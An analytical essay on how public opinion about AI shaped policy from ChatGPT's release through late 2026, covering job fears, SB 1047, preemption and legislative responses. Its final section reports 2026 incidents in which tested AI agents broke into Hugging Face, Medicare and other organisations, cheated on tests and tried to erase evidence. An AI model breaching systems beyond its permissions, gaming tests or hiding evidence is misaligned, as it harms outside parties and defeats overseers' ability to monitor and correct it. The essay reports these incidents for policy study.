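Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like those they did at work. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI. Those with access took about 40% less time and produced better work. Afterwards they were both more concerned and more excited about AI, though only temporarily. Both reactions make sense, because someone who sees a machine do an hour's work in a few minutes learns that it is useful and that an employer might need fewer people. The study used an early version of ChatGPT for a short time, so it doesn't show the effects of three years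 of daily use.

A person's job probably matters too. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted in the nine weeks after the chatbot's release. They used an AI model to classify the tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and checked a sample by hand. The model also inferred the occupations of about 494,000 users from their profiles, and the researchers matched these to an official American database of the skills each occupation needs.

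Programmers joined the conversation early. People whose jobs call for more mathematics were more likely to post something positive and less likely to post something negative, while people whose jobs call for more writing joined later and were less often positive. These are all fairly modest statistical associations. On 10 December 2022, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded with many angry messages about ethics and the devaluation of creative work. Users in countries with more individualistic cultures also joined earlier and were more negative.

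The tone of the conversation became more critical over the nine weeks. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptics joining rather than early enthusiasts changing their minds. They support this by comparing the average attitudes of users who joined early and users who joined late. The comparison is good evidence that the group of speakers changed, but weaker evidence that individuals kept their views.

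This finding does not extend to the public as a whole. Each Pew survey samples all adults, including those who never post, so a change in who speaks up cannot explain the 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023. Over those months, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5, so many people with mixed or hopeful feelings must have become mainly concerned. The growing hostility a legislator sees on social media may therefore have a different cause from the growing concern among her constituents.

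### Fears and measured job losses

The job losses economists have measured are much narrower than those people fear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do many of the tasks. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. This is a serious gap for people starting out, but they are a small part of the workforce.

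It is also hard to say how much of the gap AI caused, because higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom hit some of the same occupations. It is even harder for one person to explain a lost job. Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey whom Reuters interviewed in June 2026, had recently lost work writing letters to government officials on behalf of policy causes. She suspected AI had something to do with it but had no way to be sure.

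The public could still be right about jobs. Concern far exceeds measured losses because most of it is about the future. Pew asks about the next 20 years, and there could be fewer jobs by 2046 even if AI displaces few workers in 2026. But half of Americans fear that someone in their household will lose a job. That fear is closer to the present, so the gap between it and the losses the Stanford researchers can find is harder to explain. In the CBS survey, workers tended to think AI would reduce the number of jobs, but more of them expected it to make their own work easier than harder.

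The age pattern suggests that some people are responding to real conditions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30 and by 5 among those over 65, and the measured employment gap is also among the young. Richer voters also view AI more favourably. According to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI in April 2026, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. But young people have also read many stories about disappearing entry-level jobs, and polls taken two years apart cannot show how much of the change came from those stories and how much from experience.

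### What fear for jobs leads people to want

In the CBS survey, people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to think that it would take jobs. But experiments provide little evidence that telling people more about the threat to their jobs increases their support for stricter rules.

In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported three survey experiments in which she told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on employment. The information persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change what they wanted the government to do about welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang had thought it might turn some blame away from immigrants and foreign workers, but it did not.

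Perhaps the threat was too remote. Anil Menon and Zhang tested this in a later experiment, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, that gave respondents different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, some a few years away and others decades off. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs but had little effect on support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

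These results are good evidence that reading a paragraph about threats to jobs does not change people's views on the welfare state. Most people have held their views on welfare and immigration for years, often alongside loyalty to a party, and a short text is unlikely to change them. Opinions about AI rules are newer and may be easier to change. Welfare and immigration policies also do not address the technology itself, so someone who has just learned that machines threaten jobs may reasonably want policies that do.

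*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), a study of Spanish workers by Aina Gallego and colleagues, found little sign that workers worried about new technology wanted more compensation for those who lose out. They preferred policies that slow technological change. This fits the American polls of 2026, in which people ask for a slower pace and stricter regulation much more clearly than for any particular benefit. A government that offers only retraining may therefore leave its worried voters unsatisfied.

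By 2026, 84% of American voters already saw AI as a threat to workers, so a public information campaign could raise that share by at most 16 points. Any further effect of fear for jobs would have to come from people giving it more weight when they vote, or from their having a clearer idea of what they want government to do.

Eight in ten Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, and eight in ten want it to keep AI under human control, but the same law will not necessarily do both. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. A ban on driverless trucks would protect his job but would not make developers test their most capable models before releasing them. Mandatory tests might catch a dangerous model and still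 let a safe one take over his route. Slower development would help with both worries, which may be part of why it is so popular, but it would also delay the medical discoveries that many people in the CBS survey hoped for.

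## What did the attention that followed ChatGPT change in policy?

Governments had already gone through one wave of concern about AI before the 2026 polls, and it had largely subsided by February 2025. Some of the policies they adopted during that period are still in force, while others lasted little more than a year.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer paused, and the letter divided researchers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that people should focus on concrete, near-term harms. These include biased systems, misinformation and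 lost jobs.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement.

Members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*). On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered topics from consumer protection to biological weapons. Its most important provision for advanced AI required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No released model was clearly above that threshold at the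 time.

The peak came two days later at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

### The turn against restraint

Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law, which Hatz and colleagues attribute to a lack of consensus among its members. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the most ambitious American bill on advanced AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Within days he signed another to remove regulatory barriers and strengthen American dominance in AI.

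The organisers of the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Action". Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, records that 60 countries signed a declaration there on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president used his speech to attack excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and national security.

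Officials had not lost interest in AI, although all this looks like the decline that Downs predicted. The previous year's edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023. The American public's concern held steady. But some governments, above all the American one, became less willing to restrain the technology.

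In the United States, an election explains this better than public boredom does. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and did so after winning. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream changed while the problem stayed on the agenda.

The mix of witnesses Congress heard from also changed. Only five people testified about AI at congressional hearings in 2017, compared with 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI found that industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, while academia's share had dropped to 15%. Legislators could therefore spend far more time on AI than in 2017 but hear proportionately less from people without a commercial interest in it.

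### What outlasted the peak

The European Union's AI Act is the largest policy change that has lasted. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The original text sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a program for marking exams would face stricter rules than a spam filter. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which can do both. European governments had started to discuss the gap before ChatGPT came out, but negotiators settled the detailed duties for such models in 2023, when the models were widely discussed. The European Parliament approved the law in March 2024.

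Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must now publish certain information about them, and developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks. In July 2025 the Commission issued a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Stanford HAI notes that a coalition of 38 creative-industry bodies condemned the Commission's implementation of the law as too favourable to model developers.

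The Act is an example of a policy window. Legislators were already considering a bill when ChatGPT was released, so they only had to add to it. If the Commission had started drafting in 2023, its bill would probably have reached the Parliament after the mood had changed. The attention to ChatGPT therefore partly explains the rules on general-purpose models, but not the law as a whole.

New institutions survived too. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit to give governments their own specialists for testing advanced models. Other countries promised similar bodies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Downs would have expected the institutes to persist, but an institute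 founded to look for dangers may do different work under a government that mainly wants its companies to succeed.

American states passed many AI laws, though counts vary with what qualifies as an AI law. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 14 for 2023, while Stanford HAI gives 49 for 2023 and 131 for 2024. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives 99 for 2024 and 144 for 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Each series rises steeply. The number of bills rose faster than the number of laws, and by MultiState's figures the share of introduced bills that legislatures enacted fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025.

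Most of these laws have little to do with advanced AI. The 2023 laws that Hatz and colleagues describe include some on AI in policing, consumer profiling and faked videos in political advertising. Congress's main AI statute of the period, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, is similarly narrow. It targets intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, a harm that is easy to explain and that almost nobody defends.

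Stanford HAI reports that Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law in 2025. China announced in 2023 that a general AI law was on its legislative agenda. That law was still only planned in March 2025, when Chinese regulators finalised a narrower, binding requirement to label AI-generated content.

Biden's order was the most prominent policy to be reversed, largely because a president can revoke an order with a signature. Repealing a statute takes a majority in a legislature, and closing an agency means dismissing people who will argue for keeping it. But the order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* shows that the bill used the same threshold to decide which models it would cover. California used it again in the law it enacted a year later.

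### How officials' attention changed

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared speeches in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. The researchers sorted the speeches with language-processing software, then read some closely. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT came out, mostly because members talked about ethics and regulation.

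The four legislatures had little in common apart from the timing of their attention to AI, so ChatGPT is a more likely cause than anything in domestic politics. They did not come to share a view of the problem, and each still emphasised what it already cared about. American legislators concentrated on defence, Singaporeans on innovation and workforce skills, and members of the European Parliament on ethical governance. The Swiss said relatively little, mostly about regulation.

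Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 a year later. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant, so the larger rise among Republicans could be chance.

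They also became more pessimistic about the long term. In 2022, 37% thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good and 35% thought it would be bad. In 2023, 22% thought it would be good and 55% thought it would be bad.

Yet Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any particular policy, from a tax on robots to stronger antitrust rules. ChatGPT's release may have convinced officials that some action was needed without changing their views on which policies to adopt. That would fit the legislation of the period, when the number of bills grew but no comprehensive law passed.

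The survey's design makes this reading less secure. All respondents answered the general question, but to keep the survey short, the researchers showed each of them only five of fifteen specific policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year. With so few answers, the researchers could not have distinguished a ten-point change in support for a policy from chance. The two surveys also went to different people, so they cannot show whether individual officials changed their minds.

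Even after ChatGPT, many local officials did not feel ready to act. Across both years, 57% thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half said they did not know enough to make such decisions.

### Did the public lead the politicians?

Legislators may be paying more attention to AI in response to voters, or both groups may be reacting to the same news. Schiff tried to distinguish these explanations in a careful study of Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019.

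He counted how many messages about AI the public and members of Congress each posted per week, and how many New York Times articles mentioned the subject. He used lists of keywords to identify the issue frames in each. Then he tested whether members of Congress posted more than usual when the public did.

Interest in AI was growing everywhere in those years, and two things that both grow will look related even if neither affects the other, so a simple comparison would have misled Schiff. He began with a statistical method called ARIMA, which estimates how Congress's weekly count moves on its own. He attributed a change to the public only if this movement didn't explain it.

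When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for messages about innovation. A similar rise in Congress's messages was accompanied by only 2% more messages from the public. The New York Times was also linked to a 13% increase in congressional messages.

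These comparisons are within a single week, so they cannot show who spoke first. Schiff therefore also used a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's count from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks. If earlier public messages help predict later congressional ones, but not the other way round, the public is probably leading. He found this pattern for AI in general and for innovation. The public's messages accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

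Over 90% of the variation therefore had other sources. The result could also reflect a common cause that the newspaper count misses. For example, if online enthusiasts heard about a new AI system a week before congressional staff did, the enthusiasts would seem to lead Congress even if they had no influence on it.

Schiff drew his sample of the public from messages with the hashtag #AI, and the people who used it in 2017 were not typical voters. He suggests that the group's make-up explains its strong interest in innovation. A larger study he cites, covering 100 policy topics, found that the general public did not lead Congress, though groups that followed politics closely had a modest influence. His hashtag users may be closer to those groups than to the general public.

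The estimated effect was 13% for ethics, about the same as the New York Times's effect on AI in general, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate was only 4% for competition with other countries, so the public probably had little influence there.

The trends are stronger evidence that Congress did not get its interest in ethics mainly from the public. Over the three years, the share of its AI messages that dealt with ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. Among the public, the share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Congress's interest must have come mostly from somebody else, and academics and advocacy groups are the obvious candidates.

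Academics led the newspaper debate about AI in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, with company and university authors sharing the rest. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, especially the number warning of near-term risks.

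Politicians wrote none of the eleven pieces that argued mainly about long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight, but none of the computer scientists made that argument, and all four pieces by mathematicians came from the same person. In a small country, one active writer can therefore account for a noticeable part of the debate about extinction.

Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the sample is small. Professors like writing opinion pieces and editors like printing them, so concluding that AI is special would require knowing how many pieces professors write on other technical subjects. Swedish politicians also had good reason to write less because the important decisions were being made in Brussels.

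The two studies can both be right, because Schiff measured whose attention rose first, while Bruinsma and colleagues measured who supplied the arguments. In 2023 a consumer product drew the public's attention, and researchers and company heads wrote letters telling people what to worry about. Neither study can show what would have happened if the public had not already been interested when those letters appeared. Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, and opinion pieces show what their writers argued but not whether they influenced ministers.

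### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a more direct test, because pollsters asked voters about a specific bill shortly before officials decided on it. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, as well as versions of them that someone had spent at least $10 million modifying. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers, adopt safety plans and be able to shut down the models under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

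The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, ran several of the polls, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Critics complained that its questions favoured the bill, so the institute's director wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported a very different result from a poll by his firm, Bold Decision.

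| Poll of California voters, 2024 | What the question told them | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Arguments against | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Arguments for and against, agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

The wording explains most of the difference. Rosenblatt's question included warnings that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, but it gave no reason to support the bill. It also omitted that the rules applied only to models that cost far more to train than most startups could afford. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that such misunderstandings were common in the debate and influenced the final amendments.

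The September poll deserves the most weight, since people with opposite views agreed on the wording. It found majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). But this support was fairly soft. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, only 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. In an earlier survey, AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, 52% said Newsom should sign the bill if it reached him and 14% said he should veto it, which leaves about a third with no clear preference.

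A co-sponsor of the bill commissioned a national YouGov poll in which 80% of respondents supported signing it, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Most respondents could not vote in California, so Newsom faced little electoral pressure from them.

Legislators agreed with the majority. The American Prospect reports that an earlier version of the bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, and that the first count in the Assembly was 41 to 9. The bill's opponents then appealed to the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Eight other groups signed a joint letter asking for a veto. One of them, a technology industry association, accused legislators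 of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*).

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than by how people used them. He said it would impose strict rules on a large model answering trivial questions but none on a small one making decisions about patients. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security.

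That argument is serious, but it cannot have been his whole reason, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to developers of large models. SB 53 requires them to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The two bills differ more in what they require of companies than in which companies they cover. SB 53 relies on disclosure and omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and broad liability for catastrophic harm.

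Newsom could not have learned from the polls that a veto would hurt him politically, because they measured voters' opinions but not how much the issue mattered to them. The AI Policy Institute itself acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other issues. He had to weigh a majority who mildly preferred the bill against companies, investors and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, who strongly opposed it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than forty years.

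Experts did much to turn the failed bill into a law. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that leading experts would help the state develop its approach. In their June 2025 report, they warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. SB 53 became law within four months. Public support made it politically safe for legislators to try again, but the experts supplied a version that the governor would sign.

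### The moratorium and the fight over preemption

By 2025 the states had become the main source of American AI law, and the industry had reason to want a federal law that would override state laws. Republican leaders in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI to that summer's budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed the moratorium, and that Republican voters opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also opposed the moratorium, so its poll needs some of the same caution as those on SB 1047.

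On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. This time the outcome matched public opinion, but the number of senators who truly opposed the moratorium was well below 99. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and it was certain to lose.

Officials objected as well as voters. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against the moratorium, and seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who proposed the amendment to remove it, worried about laws in her home state of Tennessee that protect musicians from AI imitation. These people stood to lose power or protection they already had. A senator might find a poll easier to ignore than a governor from the same party.

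In both cases, existing law stayed as it was. Most Californians had wanted a new law, while most Americans had opposed the moratorium. Anyone who predicted no change would have been right both times without knowing anything about public opinion. Public opinion may have helped to stop the moratorium, but these two cases cannot show how much, because American institutions make it much easier to block a law than to pass one.

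The administration kept trying to block state AI laws. Supporters of preemption failed to get it into the annual defence bill in late 2025, so in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also told other officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by himself, though, and later that month New York's governor signed a law on frontier developers, to take effect in January 2027.

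The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, which the order itself could not do, and in March 2026 the White House published its recommendations to Congress. Passing such a law is harder than passing the moratorium that failed in 2025, which was part of a budget bill and so needed only a simple majority in the Senate. An ordinary bill generally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the 2024 elections left Republicans with only 53 seats. Preemption would therefore need support from some Democrats, who could ask for federal safety rules in return.

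## Do AI incidents lead to new rules?

Congress was still divided over preemption in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. News of other break-ins followed over the next three months. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a focusing event can produce rules for advanced AI. By early December, neither Congress nor Australia's parliament had passed a law in response, although the Australian government had promised one.

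### The break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the agents also cheated on tests and tried to hide or erase evidence.

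Developers then searched their records for similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

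One of these incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack. On 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model reached patients' records. It told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. The damage was small, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Medicare as a prized and trusted institution, and the story dominated Australian headlines.

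### Voluntary steps, inquiries and laws

The table shows the main responses in order. It also includes two measures from early July that are easy to mistake for responses.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Binding law |
| 15 July | Albanese promises national AI standards | Proposal |
| 23 July | House members introduce a "kill switch" bill | Proposal |
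| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Voluntary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Voluntary |
| 9 September | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Voluntary |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Voluntary |
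| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI"; an official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Inquiry |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry | Inquiry |
| 10 November | Australia's government announces mandatory rules for advanced AI | Proposal |
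| 19 November | House members launch an AI safety caucus | Inquiry |

The companies' own pauses had the most immediate effect. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a model planned for release in October. No legislature could have interrupted this work so quickly, but OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and its August pause did not prevent the September incident.

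The employees' letter and Amodei's essay were about how fast the industry as a whole was developing AI. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination is harder, because a company that slows alone falls behind its rivals. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

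Meta signed the White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at the Senate hearing the next day, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. He was right that the accord isn't legally binding, but voluntary promises can prepare the way for a law. Several developers had voluntarily published safety protocols before California's SB 53 required it.

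Other governments made statements without legal force. In September the leaders of Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission declared that AI must remain under human control (Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*).

The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed.

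The House caucus may outlast the news coverage of the hearing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that its 26 founders, seven of them Republicans, cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. They plan to assemble developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress whenever an AI system causes a security incident. A caucus cannot pass legislation by itself, but it could shorten the time between the next incident and a usable proposal.

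### What did the incidents cause?

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, one of the state AI laws from the summer of 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. The timing of that summer's laws therefore doesn't support the claim that the attack set off a wave of legislation.

California's two laws came after the attack, but legislators had introduced both almost seventeen months before it, on 21 February 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025; Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025). Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, traced it to a recommendation by the expert panel that Governor Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047 (Office of Senator McNerney). The Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to none on 30 August. The incidents may have made the bills easier to pass, but they cannot explain why legislators introduced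 them.

The California laws also require little of AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria for auditors seeking designation as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, shows that no developer has to hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an earlier version that gave companies an incentive to do so by protecting them from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that an approved body had certified. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. The two laws could improve audits, but they would not have required OpenAI to do anything differently if they had been in force in July.

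An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry was probably not a response to the attack, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

Some bills have a much clearer connection to an incident. The "kill switch" bill came a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Its bipartisan sponsors cited the attack, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Varona (2026), in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy later introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms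 should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Even in Congress, the break-ins were not the only cause. In early September Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. A single resignation is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it would fit Kingdon's looser use of the term. Legislators may also have found Coxon's warning more alarming because they had just heard about the attack.

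Australia provides the best evidence that an incident changed policy. Its government promised mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, then dropped them in a national plan published in December 2025 (Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*). On 15 July 2026, before he knew about the Medicare breach, Albanese changed direction and said he would legislate for national AI standards. His main concerns then were the electricity and water that data centres use, and artists' control over their work (Anadolu Agency's *'We should not treat AI as a threat'*, 2026).

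After learning of OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government ordered a rapid review by its agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced that developers of advanced AI would have to report incidents quickly and let independent evaluators examine their models. A new regulator would be able to impose large penalties (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). A law was already coming, but the breach seems to have led the government to add safety duties to it. ChatGPT similarly led EU negotiators to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act.

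The government might have added some of these duties without the breach, since the Hugging Face attack was already worrying officials everywhere. The duty to report quickly is harder to explain without the breach, because ministers were angriest about OpenAI's late notice.

A parliamentary committee has since suggested how the rules could work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says that the committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. The report also recommends that regulators be barred from punishing a company based on information it had to report, although they could still investigate independently. Without this protection, a company that discovered a breach would have a reason to describe it as vaguely as possible. None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, but it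 has abandoned a promise of mandatory rules before.

### An unchanged fear of losing control

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. In the months between, AI agents broke into real systems and the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace.

The simplest explanation is that the incidents changed few minds. People who already feared losing control of AI could see them as confirmation, while others could see them as ordinary hacking with a new tool. This fits the polls, in which about as many Americans said in February as in September that AI development was too fast. It also counts somewhat against Schubert's expectation that harm from a poorly understood and growing technology would cause much more alarm than an oil spill, although Schubert was discussing an incident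 that killed about 1,000 people and these incidents killed nobody.

The figure was flat, but two polls cannot show whether concern fell and then recovered between them. A question about what *could* happen also doesn't distinguish people who think a disaster is remotely possible from people who lie awake worrying about it. Suppose 10% of voters were very worried and 52% slightly worried in 2025, and 30% and 32% a year later. The total would still be 62%, but politicians would face three times as many very worried voters.

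The total can therefore stay steady even when salience rises sharply. But Congress is unlikely to have become more active because a new majority feared AI, since that majority already existed. Members probably reacted to the incidents, to warnings from inside the companies, and to how strongly their voters felt. Australians were also wary already. In an August survey, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

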